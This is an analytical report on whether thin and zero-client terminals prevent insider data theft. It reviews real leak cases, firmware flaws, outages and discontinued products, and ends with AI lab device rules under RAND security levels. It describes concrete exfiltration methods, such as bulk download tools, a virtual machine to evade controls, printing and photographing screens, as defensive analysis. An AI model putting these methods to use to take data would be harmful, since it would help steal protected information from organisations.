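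Some banks gave staff remote access to the PCs they had left in the office. Wipro's *A Global Swiss Bank Migrates to Remote Working Environment for Continued Operations* describes an unnamed bank that had virtual desktops for 40,000 users and gave another 50,000 remote control of their office PCs. Wipro, which did the work, says the rollout took two to three weeks. NIST had advised reserving such access for exceptional cases, and a pandemic surely qualifies. But the bank now had 50,000 more machines to protect against remote attacks.

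Later in 2020 UBS was testing a Microsoft Surface that ran Office, Teams and OneDrive on the device itself and used the virtual desktop only for business applications. This is presumably more convenient, particularly for video calls, but it also means that documents can again be stored on the laptop's disk.

### What firms buy now

By January 2026, shared desktops with GPUs had become a serious option for traders. Nutanix lists three anonymous customers. One had 2,000 bond traders, each with four 4K screens and 64 gigabytes of memory, or 128 terabytes in total. Another had more than 800 traders with four screens each, and the third had over 700 with three large screens each. All three used NVIDIA graphics cards that several desktops can share. If these customers are satisfied, sharing a GPU is less of a problem than ClearCube suggests, though Nutanix doesn't publish their response times.

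The first customer's desktops were persistent, as were 90% of the second's, while the third's were non-persistent. Persistent desktops suit traders who spend years arranging their screens, but they lack the protection against lasting malware that a fresh desktop offers.

Firms can still buy a dedicated machine for each trader. Options, which runs technology for trading firms, offers each user a hosted computer with a 16-core processor, a fast local disk and an NVIDIA GPU in its *HDI Solution*. HPE's Moonshot, the blade system that Philip was promoting, has reached end of life, and Nutanix is marketing to its former buyers.

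Disaster recovery remains a large part of the sales pitch. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act took effect in January 2025 and requires financial firms to show that they can restore critical operations quickly. Nutanix promotes virtual desktops as a way to comply, because traders can log in from another site and find the same desktop. It also mentions insider theft, but warns that staff often copy trading data into spreadsheets and shared folders. Even if those copies are now in the data centre, the firm may not know who has them.

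Few of these buyers specifically need zero clients. Options lets people connect from thin clients, laptops or personal devices. A firm that allows all of these has centralised its computers but does not control which devices people use to reach them.

### Traders and quantitative researchers

A trader mostly uses finished applications to watch the market and place orders. A quantitative researcher, or quant, looks for patterns in large sets of market data and writes code to test whether trading on them would have made money. The two jobs overlap, and Cisco was already describing the modern trader as a quant "with programming skills" who could adjust trading models during the day. But traders and quants use their computers for different work, and the quant's work is much closer to an AI researcher's.

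Quants may need only one or two screens for their code, but they need to install software libraries, run several programming tools at once and start long calculations. Options lists quantitative analysis among the uses of its hosted computer, which can have up to 192 gigabytes of memory. That is three times what Nutanix's bond traders had, which suggests that some quants run large calculations on their own workstation instead of sending everything to a cluster. Philip says ordinary shared desktops serve traders, quants and developers badly.

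There is more evidence about developers at banks than about quants. United Overseas Bank (UOB) in Singapore moved 3,000 IT developers to virtual desktops in 2020. VMware (2020), whose software UOB used, says the move took 21 days, when it would usually take up to three months. The developers later launched a digital bank in Indonesia and a cash management app for companies, according to Finextra's *UOB creates virtual desktop for IT home working*. This shows that thousands of programmers can do their jobs on remote desktops. But it is weaker evidence about research, because banking apps don't usually require huge datasets or long numerical experiments.

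UBS went further with DevCloud, a cloud platform for writing software, and expected to do most of its software engineering there by the middle of 2021. Its risk management platform also runs millions of calculations a day in the cloud, and UBS reports that they became twice as fast while infrastructure costs fell by 40%. An engineer who works this way doesn't need a powerful computer at the desk, whether or not that computer has a disk.

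QuantumRoot, which develops automated trading software for hedge funds, does the work closest to that of quants. Its developers live in several countries, and each needed two dedicated workstations, one for writing and testing code and the other for continuous integration (automatically combining and checking everyone's changes). QuantumRoot put the workstations in data centres in the United States and Europe and let developers choose between Windows and Linux. HP, whose PCoIP protocol connects the developers to their workstations, reports that the tools became more responsive, especially over slow connections.

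QuantumRoot also made the clipboard one-way. A developer can copy an example from a website and paste it into a program on the workstation, but can't paste the company's code back onto the local machine. This is a good compromise for programmers, who constantly need material from outside and seldom need to send much out. It restricts only the clipboard, though, so a developer may still be able to upload trading code from the workstation.

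## Leaks from organisations that controlled their terminals

On his last day at Goldman Sachs in June 2009, the programmer Sergey Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of the bank's high-frequency trading code to a server in Germany, and he later downloaded the code at home. A zero client on his desk would not have stopped the upload, because the code would have gone from the data centre to the internet without passing through the terminal.

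Other people took other routes, and for some of them a terminal could have mattered a great deal. Two things are worth knowing about each leak: what kind of machine the person used, and whether a stateless terminal would have stopped them. The second depends on the settings, so assume that administrators have blocked USB storage at the terminal and changed nothing on the servers. (A PCoIP zero client still on its factory settings would stop hardly anyone.)

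### Manning's discs

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, arrived at a base in Iraq in October 2009. Her job included downloading reports of military incidents and plotting them on maps, so nobody would have been surprised to find thousands of them on her computer. According to *United States v. Manning* (U.S. Army Court of Criminal Appeals), she copied the reports to a CD, carried it from the secure facility to her living quarters and loaded it onto her own laptop. She later took out 700 assessments of Guantanamo detainees and about 250,000 State Department cables the same way.

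To download the cables, she installed Wget, a free bulk-download program, on her SIPRNet computer without permission. It fetched them directly from the State Department's server while she worked on other things. The court describes the cables being downloaded to her hard drive, so she wasn't using a stateless terminal.

A terminal without a disc writer would have stopped Chelsea Manning from copying the cables to disc. If her remote desktop let her run new programs, she could probably still have downloaded them with Wget, but they would have stayed in a folder on a server. Printing them at one sheet each would have taken 500 reams of paper, which weigh over a tonne.

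Manning's unit might not have tolerated such a terminal. In online messages that the court quotes, she wrote that people constantly carried unmarked CDs to and from the classified networks, that they watched films and music videos at their desks, and that "the culture fed opportunities." An office that depended on discs would probably have kept a disc writer somewhere, and might not have guarded it well.

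A court-martial sentenced Chelsea Manning to 35 years in prison, and President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017. The appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence the following year (The Washington Times, 2018).

### What was on Snowden's desk

In August 2013, NBC News reported that Edward Snowden had used a thin client to take documents from the NSA. According to the extract in beSpacific's *NBC Reports*, the servers were 5,000 miles away, at the agency's headquarters. NBC's sources blamed an antiquated system, a few thumb drives and Snowden's privileges as a system administrator. If this account were complete, the leak would be a serious failure for terminals.

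The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) later gave a fuller account of the hardware. The NSA's site in Hawaii was partway through replacing its PCs with thin clients, and some desks had a compromise called "thin-on-thick", a full PC that its user operated only as a host for a virtual desktop. This gave the agency some of the benefits of thin clients, such as uniform security policies, without the cost of new terminals, and it used the many PCs the site had recently bought.

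Snowden, then working there for the contractor Dell, asked for one of these machines in late August 2012. They were common enough that he needed no special approval. The committee says the arrangement "opened up a loophole for Snowden to exploit".

Redactions hide the exact loophole, but the committee cites an NSA document about the purpose of a working CD-ROM and USB drive. Officials also confirmed in June 2013 that Snowden used a thumb drive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Snowden smuggled out data on thumb drive, officials say* (2013). So NBC was right that Hawaii used thin clients, but Snowden took the data out through a PC.

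Snowden did most of his work before that final step on servers, and a terminal would not have prevented it. He began mass downloads on July 12, 2012, more than a month before he asked for the PC, using bulk download tools, again including Wget, that the NSA kept for its administrators. He saved the files to his personal network drive. The committee says he also used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' drives, and obtained some colleagues' credentials to reach files he couldn't open himself.

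A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's drive was unusually full and asked about it, but Snowden's explanation fitted his job. His duties included moving large numbers of files between servers, so the copying set off no alarm. "His job was to do what he did," one official said in NPR's *Officials* (2013).

In March 2013 Edward Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, at a different NSA building. The new job gave him access to more documents, but his new desk had no thin-on-thick PC, so he had to drive 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours to take documents out. His new work gave him no other reason to go there.

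This is the closest any of these cases comes to an experiment. The same person, with the same aim and better access, could not get the files out from his new desk but could from another. The declassified text doesn't identify the machine on the new desk, which may have been a thin client or a PC with its ports disabled, so it isn't clear which of these stopped him. He only had to drive across the island to get around the obstacle, because the old PCs were still in use. Replacing most PCs but leaving a few unguarded does little to stop a determined insider, who can use the ones that remain.

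Snowden and his supporters reject the committee's conclusions, as The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports, and the committee did not interview him or his co-workers directly. The accounts conflict most sharply over passwords. The NSA suggested in a memo that he captured a colleague's password without the man's knowledge, while Snowden denies stealing passwords or tricking anyone out of them, according to MPR News' *NSA* (2014). The committee's passages about the PCs seem more reliable, because they come from the NSA's own answers and are more embarrassing for the agency than for Snowden.

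Prosecutors charged him in June 2013, but he has lived in Russia since that month, so no court has tested the evidence.

### Administrators and the NSA's repairs

The NSA already barred ordinary staff from copying files to thumb drives. According to The Register (2013), Snowden could get round the rule because he was an administrator, and if anyone had asked, he could have said he was repairing a corrupted drive. A system of terminals also needs an administrator, who has privileged access to the servers where all the files are stored.

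The documents were also easy to reach. Officials told NPR that the NSA had put them on its internal website, in a file-sharing area that anyone with the right type of Top Secret clearance could open. The agency did this partly because intelligence services had failed to share what they knew before the attacks of September 11, 2001. It asked Snowden to move the more sensitive documents somewhere safer, which gave him a good excuse for handling them.

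The House committee says three fairly simple measures would have prevented the theft or greatly reduced it: detecting the misuse of bulk download tools, physically disabling removable media for people who don't need it, and requiring two people for any transfer to removable media. None requires a thin client, though terminals make it easier to disable removable media. Lonny Anderson, the NSA's technology chief, told NPR in September 2013 that the agency had confined removable storage to areas under two-person control. It also planned to tag sensitive documents to limit who could open them and record what people did with them.

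The NSA drew up 40 security improvements and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34 of them. In August 2016, however, an audit by the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General examined seven that concerned powerful accounts and found that the NSA had fully implemented two and partly implemented two. It had not effectively carried out the other three, which were to monitor privileged users with suitable technology, to reduce their number, and to reduce the number of people authorised to transfer data with removable media.

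The auditors also saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, ten years after the Los Alamos breach exposed the same weakness. Unlocked racks are a worse problem once an organisation has moved everyone's files into them.

### Three thefts of trading code

Trading code is closer to what an AI lab has to protect than diplomatic cables are, because it is a product of expensive research and a competitor could use it immediately. Three criminal cases from about the same time as Manning's each involved a different way of taking it.

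Aleynikov had a job waiting at Teza, a new trading firm in Chicago. Goldman found the upload in its own network records, and the FBI arrested him within a month. A federal jury convicted him, an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2012, and New York's highest court upheld a separate state conviction in 2018. Blocking uploads from the machines that held the code would have helped. Programmers dislike such blocks because they use outside websites all day, but a company can let them read a site without letting them send files to it.

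Yihao Pu, an engineer at the Chicago investment firm Citadel, copied confidential trading files to his own storage devices in 2010 and 2011. He could run software of his choice on his work computer, so he used a virtual machine to get round Citadel's security measures against such copying. He pleaded guilty and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison, but in 2016 an appeals court ordered a new sentencing because it doubted the judge's calculation of the loss.

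A stateless terminal would have helped more in this case than in the other two. On a PC, the restrictions run on the same machine that the person trying to evade them is using. With a stateless terminal, Pu could still have run a virtual machine on a remote workstation, but his storage devices would have been at his desk, connected to a terminal he couldn't reprogram.

Samarth Agrawal, who worked at Société Générale in New York, printed the bank's trading code in 2009 and took the pages home to New Jersey in a backpack. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2013. Printing the code made his legal position worse, because the federal law on stolen goods covered his paper copies but not Aleynikov's upload. The judges held that code without a physical form did not count as goods.

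A terminal would not have stopped Agrawal from printing the code. The bank could have blocked most staff from printing it, since they rarely need it on paper, or asked them to justify large print jobs. It could also have checked bags, but few banks would want to search their traders every evening.

### Paper, cameras and memory

Jack Teixeira maintained classified workstations for an intelligence unit of the Air National Guard in Massachusetts. From January 2022 he shared secrets with online acquaintances on Discord, a chat platform. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* describes hundreds of searches he ran on a secure workstation for classified documents unrelated to his duties. At first he typed out text from the documents, and later he posted images of hundreds of them.

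According to the FBI's affidavit, he told another member of the group that he was afraid of being caught transcribing at work, so he switched to taking documents home and photographing them there. The department doesn't identify the type of workstation he used, but a terminal would not have stopped either method, because he needed only a screen and a printer.

Teixeira's superiors warned him once about taking notes on classified intelligence and once about his "deep dives" into it, but he kept his access. The Air Force investigated his unit separately from the criminal case. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* reports that nobody monitored printing, so night-shift staff could print large quantities without supervision. At a later court-martial, Teixeira accepted a dishonourable discharge with no jail time beyond his 15-year sentence, as reported by Casey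 (2025) in *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to obstructing justice*.

Print records help investigators more than they deter leakers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum*, NSA contractor Reality Winner printed a classified intelligence report in May 2017 and sent it to a news outlet. Investigators quickly identified her because only six people had printed the report. She was sentenced to five years and three months, but the report was already public.

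The U.S. Department of Justice told the court that Terry Albury, an FBI agent, took information for about 18 months, partly by printing it in a way that hid which documents it came from. He also photographed his screen. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison. A log of document names would have missed much of his printing, so an organisation that relies on print records also needs to know what was on the pages.

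A camera can capture more data from a screen than a person could read. *CyberEye* (Wei, 2022) showed that an attacker could recover complete files from a recording of a virtual desktop session, even when the system blocks file transfers. Organisations can keep phones out of the room, as SCIFs do, but this is much harder for a company whose staff work in open-plan offices or at home.

Some leakers pass on secrets without copying them. Henry Frese, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, passed secrets to two journalists and an overseas consultant on at least 19 occasions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2020). He told the journalists much of it by word of mouth. Prosecutors sought nine years in prison, and the judge sentenced him to two and a half. The agency had put thousands of its people on Sun Ray terminals by 2006, but even if Frese used one, it could not have stopped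 him from repeating what he had read.

Nobody could memorise 250,000 cables, but a reader can remember one sentence about what a foreign government is planning, and that sentence may be the most valuable part of a report. The main defence is to let fewer people read the report.

### Who could log in to SIPRNet

The Defense Department had trouble limiting access to SIPRNET, the network that Manning used. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019) examined whether the Army, Navy and Air Force had fixed problems that earlier audits had found. An access point here means any physical or logical connection through which someone can use the network. The auditors looked at locks, guards, security containers, firewalls, permission settings and login tokens.

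The auditors reviewed two sites for each service, including Fort Hood in Texas and Naval Station Norfolk in Virginia. The services had not corrected the earlier problems. Officials had no process for checking that the forms authorising people to use SIPRNet were accurate and complete, or that users had done their annual security training. Most of the audit is classified, so it may contain worse findings. The department was still working on some of the recommendations when the auditors published their summary in March 2019, nearly nine years after Manning's arrest.

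Although an incomplete form is not a leak, an office that can't prove it approved somebody's access may also fail to notice when that person changes jobs and no longer needs it.

### The routes compared

The table lists the main route in each case. For several of them, the public record doesn't identify the type of computer.

| Case | Route out | Machine in use | Would a stateless terminal block it? | Other control that would help |
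|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning, 2009–10 | Writable discs | PC with a hard drive | Yes, without a disc writer | Removing disc writers; alerts for bulk downloads |
| Snowden, 2012–13 | Removable media | PC running a virtual desktop | Yes, if no such PCs remained | Two people for every transfer |
| Pu, 2010–11 | Personal storage devices | Computer that could run his own software | Yes | A ban on unapproved software |
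| Aleynikov, 2009 | Upload to an outside server | Not identified | No | Blocking uploads |
| Agrawal, 2009 | Printed code | Not identified | No | Limits on printing code |
| Teixeira, 2022–23 | Transcribed text, paper and photographs | "Secure workstation" | No | Narrower access; supervised printing |
| Winner, 2017 | A printed report | Not identified | No | Approval for printing; bag searches |
| Albury, 2016–17 | Printing and photographs | Classified FBI computer | No | Checks on printed content; no cameras |
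| Frese, 2018–19 | Word of mouth | Not identified | No | Narrower access |

A stateless terminal with storage blocked would have closed the main route in three of the nine cases, including the two largest government leaks. The House committee says that Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents, which would make a pile more than three miles high if printed, while Teixeira's printouts ran to hundreds of pages. Someone who can't use discs or thumb drives can switch to paper or a camera, but can't take nearly as much. Aleynikov is the exception, because he used a network connection, which can carry as much as a drive.

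HP's claim that no business information ever leaves the data centre is therefore true only of files that would otherwise have left through the terminal's own ports. The other six leaks went out by printer, camera, internet connection or word of mouth.

The terminals' main selling point, that they keep no data after a session, is also less relevant than it looks. There is no evidence in any of the nine cases that someone recovered data left on a desk machine's disk. Closed ports and a machine that its user cannot reprogram would have helped against Manning, Snowden and Pu. A well-managed PC can have closed ports too, which might have been enough to stop an analyst like Manning. They would have been a weaker obstacle to Pu, who defeated his PC's restrictions, or to an administrator like Snowden.

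### Leaks that left no court record

Nine cases can show that a route exists, but not how often people use it or how many leaks terminals have prevented. An employee who plugs a memory stick into a locked terminal and finds that nothing happens will probably give up, and no prosecutor will hear about it. Terminals might have deterred hundreds of thefts that would never appear in a table like this.

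Undiscovered thefts are also missing, and these cases give some reason to think there are many. Manning was caught because she confided in a hacker, who reported her. Snowden identified himself publicly. Teixeira's documents spread beyond his chat group, and the police found the Los Alamos files by accident during a drug investigation. Citadel and Goldman did better because their own staff noticed unusual data or transfers.

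The list therefore over-represents people who wanted an audience. A spy who copies files for a foreign government has every reason to keep quiet, and that government won't publish them. Companies may also prefer to settle a theft privately if a trial would reveal how weak their security was. The attackers RAND places at SL4 and SL5 are among the least likely to appear in court records, and the most capable may not need an employee's help.

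We also can't tell whether people at terminals leak less often than people at PCs. We would need to know how many people use each kind of machine, how sensitive the material they could open was, and how many leaks there were, including undiscovered ones. Even with those figures, a lower leak rate among terminal users might have little to do with the terminals, because organisations that buy them probably also search bags and monitor printing more carefully.

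## Security flaws, outages and discontinued products

A terminal that stores nothing is useless without the server that supplies its settings and the one that supplies its picture. An organisation that uses such terminals also depends on their manufacturer, because usually only the manufacturer can fix the firmware.

### Dell's unprotected settings files

In December 2020 Dell announced two flaws in ThinOS, the small operating system on its Wyse thin clients. Both scored 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale. Forescout now employs the researchers who found the flaws, and its *Dell Wyse Thin Client Vulnerability* estimates that about 6,000 organisations in the United States, including many healthcare providers, used Wyse terminals.

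By default, the terminals fetched their firmware and settings from a file server on the office network that required no password. The settings files, unlike the firmware files, had no digital signatures. The terminals also needed write access to one of the settings files, so anyone else on the network could write to it too. Each terminal looked for a file named after its user, which allowed an attacker to target a specific person.

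An attacker who changed the settings could take remote control of a terminal, capture the user's remote desktop password or redirect the terminal to a fake server. Restarting the terminal would only have made it fetch the attacker's settings again. The terminal held no documents, but the password gave access to those in the data centre.

Neither Dell nor Forescout reported any attacks that used the flaws. Dell's *DSA-2020-281* (2020) offers an update with safer default settings and a free upgrade to ThinOS 9, which doesn't take settings from a file server. Customers could also encrypt the connection to the server and make its files read-only. But six of the 11 models on Forescout's list could not run ThinOS 9, and two of those six, the 3020 and the 3030 LT, are also missing from Dell's list of updates. Owners of those two models had to fix the server or manage the terminals another way.

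### The gap in IGEL's startup check

IGEL sells an operating system that turns PCs and thin clients into terminals. The system relies on Secure Boot, which checks the digital signature of a computer's startup software. In version 10, Secure Boot checked the kernel (the core of the operating system), but the kernel did not check the partition that held the rest of the system. The researcher Zack Didcott found that an attacker could therefore replace that partition and the machine would still start.

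This attack required physical access, so it was much harder than the one on Dell's terminals. But someone left alone with a terminal could have installed a system that recorded passwords and survived every restart, which a stateless terminal is supposed to prevent.

IGEL's *ISN 2025-22* (2025) advises customers to move to version 11 or 12, which check every partition. IGEL had already stopped maintaining version 10. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-47827* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in October 2025 and set a November 4 deadline for dealing with it.

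Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025101462* (2025) reports that the attacks using this flaw in IGEL's terminal operating system were against Windows users. They probably worked because many ordinary PCs accept IGEL's signed startup software as genuine, so an attacker can bring it on a USB stick. The attacks are therefore poor evidence that anyone broke into an IGEL terminal.

### Flaws in PCoIP firmware

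A PCoIP zero client has no Windows or Linux, but it still needs software to communicate over a network. Teradici used software from the company Treck for this, and researchers found a group of flaws in it known as Ripple20. In *Advisory on Ripple20 security vulnerabilities*, van der Meulen (2020) told Teradici's customers that older firmware for its zero clients and remote workstation cards was affected.

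The flaws could make a device read parts of its memory that it should not. In general, an attacker can use this kind of flaw to crash a device or learn what is in its memory, and a zero client's memory holds the session keys and the latest screen image. Teradici reported no attacks and fixed the flaws in new firmware. According to its *PCoIP Zero Client Firmware FAQ*, only owners with a paid licence or a terminal bought within the past year were entitled to the latest version. Everyone else could download an older version, free until the end of 2020. Organisations that bought terminals to save on maintenance may not have expected to pay for the latest firmware.

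Dell's *DSA-2021-056* (2021) covers further flaws in the Treck software inside PCoIP terminals, and Dell rated their impact critical. In 2022, Teradici's terminals turned out not to fully check the identity of Amazon's server when connecting to its virtual desktops, so an attacker on the network between the two could intercept the connection.

CVELogic's *teradici tera2_pcoip_zero_client_firmware CVE Vulnerabilities (1)*, a page that collects public records of flaws in this firmware, lists only the Amazon flaw. The Treck flaws are missing, presumably because the records list them under Treck's name. A buyer who judged the terminal by that page would think it had a nearly perfect record.

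### How a laptop compares

A zero client still has much less for an attacker to exploit than a laptop does. A laptop opens email attachments, runs code from websites and usually lets its user install programs, and a flaw in any of that software may let an attacker in. Teradici found that its zero clients were not vulnerable to Spectre or Meltdown, processor flaws announced in 2018 that affected most PCs at the time. Attackers generally have to run their own code on a machine to exploit those flaws, and a zero client normally runs only signed firmware.

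Thin clients are closer to laptops, in that they need patches for the ordinary software they run, such as browsers. Dell's *DSA-2026-056* (2026) fixes flaws in ThinOS 10 from the Chrome browser, OpenSSL (encryption software) and Samba (file-sharing software). A later update from Dell (2026) fixes others in basic components that many Linux computers also use. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2025) urged ThinOS 10 users to patch immediately because a flaw rated 9.6 out of 10 let remote attackers bypass important protections. In February 2026 the UAE Cyber Security Council warned of flaws rated up to 10.0 in ThinPro, HP's Linux-based system for thin clients.

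The comparison also has to include the remote desktop that the zero client connects to. If someone opens a malicious attachment on a remote Windows desktop, the malware runs in the data centre, and the zero client makes no difference. The organisation still has to patch Windows, the browser and the email program, though in fewer places. It also has to update the terminal's firmware, which is easy to neglect on a device that is supposed to need no maintenance.

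### When the servers fail

If each laptop in an office of 1,000 people fails for one working day every five years, the office loses about 200 working days a year. Those failures are spread out, and someone with a broken laptop can often borrow another. If the office uses terminals instead, and the central system fails for one day every five years, the average loss is also 200 working days a year, but all 1,000 people lose the same day and borrowing another terminal doesn't help.

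Organisations run duplicate servers to make this less likely, but the duplicates don't cover every fault. Horizon, a widely used virtual desktop product, used to belong to VMware and now belongs to Omnissa. In its August 2026 release notes, Omnissa (2026) lists a fault that could cause Horizon's broker, after running for a long time, to use up its network connections and lose contact with the system that manages the virtual machines. Another fault left people unable to reach their desktops through one login service after an upgrade. On one type of server, desktops still can't refresh when the main broker is down, even if its replica is working.

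Omnissa has fixed the first two. It doesn't say how many people lost access. Any large software product has a list like this, but a bug in the broker can stop a whole office from working, while a similar bug on a laptop would normally stop one person.

Even a security update can cause an outage. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported outages at the NSA and JPMorgan Chase within a week of each other. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA outage to patching software flaws. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the week's outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The reports did not identify terminals as the cause of either outage. The explanation for the NSA outage shows why administrators may hesitate to patch a server that everyone needs, even though waiting leaves a known flaw open.

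PCs can also fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. The update would not have crashed a zero client, but it could have crashed the Windows desktop that the client connects to. Administrators could have repaired those desktops without visiting each desk, and replaced any non-persistent ones from a clean master image. So although centralising desktops can make an outage affect more users, it can also make the repair quicker.

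A break-in at the data centre may be worse than an outage. Virtual desktops run on a hypervisor, and whoever controls it can copy a desktop's disk, read its memory or switch it off. Encrypting the connection between the terminal and the data centre doesn't prevent this, because the data is decrypted at both ends. In February 2023 CISA and the FBI reported that a ransomware campaign called ESXiArgs had compromised more than 3,800 servers running ESXi, VMware's hypervisor. The ransomware encrypted files that the virtual machines needed to start. Many organisations use ESXi to host virtual desktops, but the agencies did not say how many of the compromised servers did so.

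Remote workstations limit this danger because there may be no shared hypervisor to attack. They still share a broker, a login service, administrators' accounts and perhaps a remote-access gateway. Attackers have often exploited such gateways.

### The end of the Sun Ray

In the summer of 2013 Oracle stopped developing its virtual desktop software and the Sun Ray, the terminal that the Defense Intelligence Agency had given to thousands of analysts. Oracle's explanation, quoted by The Register, was that it wanted to bring its desktop products more closely into line with its "overall core business strategy".

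Oracle's *New Feature Development Ended for Sun Ray* (2013) gave customers until February 28, 2014 to order more terminals and set August 31, 2014 as the last shipping date. The same dates applied to the terminals' smart cards. Oracle advised customers to place final orders early because it could not guarantee supply.

Users had some time to switch to other products. Oracle extended full support for the Sun Ray software by three years, to November 2017, and promised hardware support for at least five years after the last shipment. The terminals could have lasted longer, as Oracle noted that some from the first two generations were still in daily use. But a Sun Ray needs its server software, and Oracle's *Sun Ray Products* now lists only "sustaining" support, the company's most limited level. An organisation that wanted a fully supported system had to replace both the software and the terminals,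 even if the terminals still worked.

### Where PCoIP zero clients stand

PCoIP is also being phased out, though more slowly and with more companies involved. VMware announced in March 2023 that it would drop the protocol from Horizon. VMware pointed out that PCoIP belonged to HP. It had its own protocol, Blast, which a PCoIP zero client can't use.

In *Horizon to remove PCoIP support in 2025*, De Nike (2025) wrote that HP had added Blast to its newer Trusted Zero Client and that several manufacturers sold compatible models, which she called good news for people who loved zero clients. She managed the Omnissa team responsible for Blast, so her advice must have seemed safe to follow, but HP discontinued the Trusted Zero Client little more than a year later.

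ClearCube's *What's Planned for PCoIP, Tera2 Zero Clients, and the New Trusted Zero* reproduces in full HP's April 2026 notice, which ended sales of the Trusted Zero clients on April 9. HP would issue no more updates or patches for them, and its remaining setup and troubleshooting help stopped on October 31, 2026. The older Tera2 zero clients, which customers had been advised to replace with Trusted Zero, keep their support until December 31, 2029, more than three years longer.

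The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Product | New sales or customers | Support | What users have to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Ray 3 terminals | Last orders February 2014 | Full software support ended November 2017 | Terminals and server software |
| HP Trusted Zero Client | Ended April 2026 | Ended October 2026 | Terminals, if they need security patches |
| Tera2 zero client | ClearCube still sells them | Ends December 2029 | Terminals, or sooner if the host drops PCoIP |
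| PCoIP on Amazon's virtual desktops | New customers until July 2026 | Ends October 2027 | Zero clients; other devices may need new software |
| PCoIP in Horizon | Still optional on the host | Removed from the client software in August 2026 | Zero clients, once the host drops PCoIP |

How long a terminal stays usable may depend less on the date in HP's notice than on the service it connects to. Amazon's virtual desktop service will stop supporting PCoIP on October 31, 2027, including in the separate cloud regions it runs for US government customers. Anyone who uses a Tera2 terminal with that service will need a new device by then, even though HP will support the old one for another 26 months.

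Leung (2026) explains in *Horizon 8 2606* that Omnissa has removed PCoIP from the Horizon software people install on their own devices, but still offers it as an option on the host, and that existing systems keep their settings when administrators upgrade them. Zero clients connect using their own firmware, so they should continue to work if the host has PCoIP. However, the host software no longer installs PCoIP by default, so an administrator who sets up a new desktop without selecting it could lock out everyone with a zero client.

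An organisation can also delay the change by staying on Horizon's extended-support branch. De Nike promised three years of fixes for a branch that still includes PCoIP. Omnissa (2026) released version 2603 in April 2026, so those fixes would end around April 2029.

WWT's *It's the end of the PCoIP world as we know it* calls the old terminals "aging doorstops", which will be fairly accurate for customers who used them only with Horizon. WWT helps companies install new systems, so it benefits when they replace old ones.

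### A chip that does one job

The Tera2 chip in a PCoIP zero client handles PCoIP in hardware, so the terminal needs little software. But the chip can't handle a protocol that its designers did not build in, which makes the terminal hard to keep in service.

According to Amazon Web Services' *PCoIP-based WorkSpaces Personal end of support*, Amazon can switch a virtual desktop from PCoIP to its own protocol, DCV, in up to 40 minutes at no extra charge, and it restores the old version if the change fails. A laptop user then needs only a current version of Amazon's program, but a zero client user needs a new terminal because PCoIP is part of the hardware. The organisation also has to test the new terminal with its monitors, smart cards and other equipment, and a government user may need fresh approval for it.

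The owner of a zero client can't add another protocol, even if the chip could support it, because the signature check on new firmware blocks the owner's code as well as an attacker's. When the manufacturer stops issuing firmware, nobody else can fix a newly discovered flaw. The owner of a PC, by contrast, can usually install another company's operating system.

IT Brief New Zealand quotes Leostream, which sells connection software for many kinds of terminal, warning about being "locked into a successor product". Leostream stood to gain customers from the warning, but events have supported it. Support for several protocols would not have protected buyers either. The Trusted Zero Client could use both PCoIP and Blast, but its buyers still stopped getting patches because they depended on HP for the terminal's software.

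HP abandoned most of its virtual desktop (VDI) business within five years, despite an investment that ITdaily's *HP buries VDI ambitions despite earlier acquisition* puts at $280 million. It now offers some customers Remote Graphics Software, an older HP product for connecting to workstations remotely.

ClearCube says it is now the only source of new Tera2 zero clients. It advertises "unattackable security" for its terminals in general, which no maker can honestly promise, as the flaws in PCoIP firmware showed. It also sells a "Zero+" terminal, which is a thin client under the definitions used here because it runs Linux. The Zero+ can probably adapt more easily than a zero client when a protocol disappears, but somebody will have to keep its Linux up to date.

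## What AI security standards and labs say about researchers' devices

A frontier AI lab choosing devices for its researchers can consult three detailed public documents: RAND's reports on model weights (2024) and algorithmic insights (2026), and a draft standard for SL5. All three restrict where sensitive data may go, and some of their rules would make a laptop work much more like a terminal.

RAND's levels are cumulative, and the table gives the main rules at each one that affect a researcher's computer.

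| Level | To protect model weights | To protect algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff keep sensitive files on company systems, largely on trust | Monitoring software runs on computers that store insights |
| 2 | No weights on laptops; encrypted disks on all company devices | Staff may keep local copies on encrypted, centrally managed devices |
| 3 | Even authorised staff can't read the weights directly, except in an isolated room | No personal devices; limits on USB storage, the clipboard and screen capture |
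| 4 | Devices with few functions, like a Chromebook | Remote access only from approved, fixed offices |
| 5 | Weights on an isolated network; regular device inspections | No remote work |

A lab can choose a different level for each asset. RAND gives the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. The rules for insights would then still allow local copies, although the stricter rules for weights would limit what else the researchers' computers could do.

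### Weights: off the laptop, then out of reach

At SL2, RAND wants weights to exist only on servers, and nobody may turn them into an ordinary file that could be saved anywhere. Researchers can keep their laptops and connect from home through a VPN. To work with the weights, they need a hardware security key, a small device that proves who they are, and must use it again after a short break, such as 60 seconds. A stolen laptop therefore contains no weights, but a researcher with access to the server may still be able to copy them there.

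SL3 deals with that by taking away direct read access, even from authorised staff. RAND offers three ways for them to keep working.

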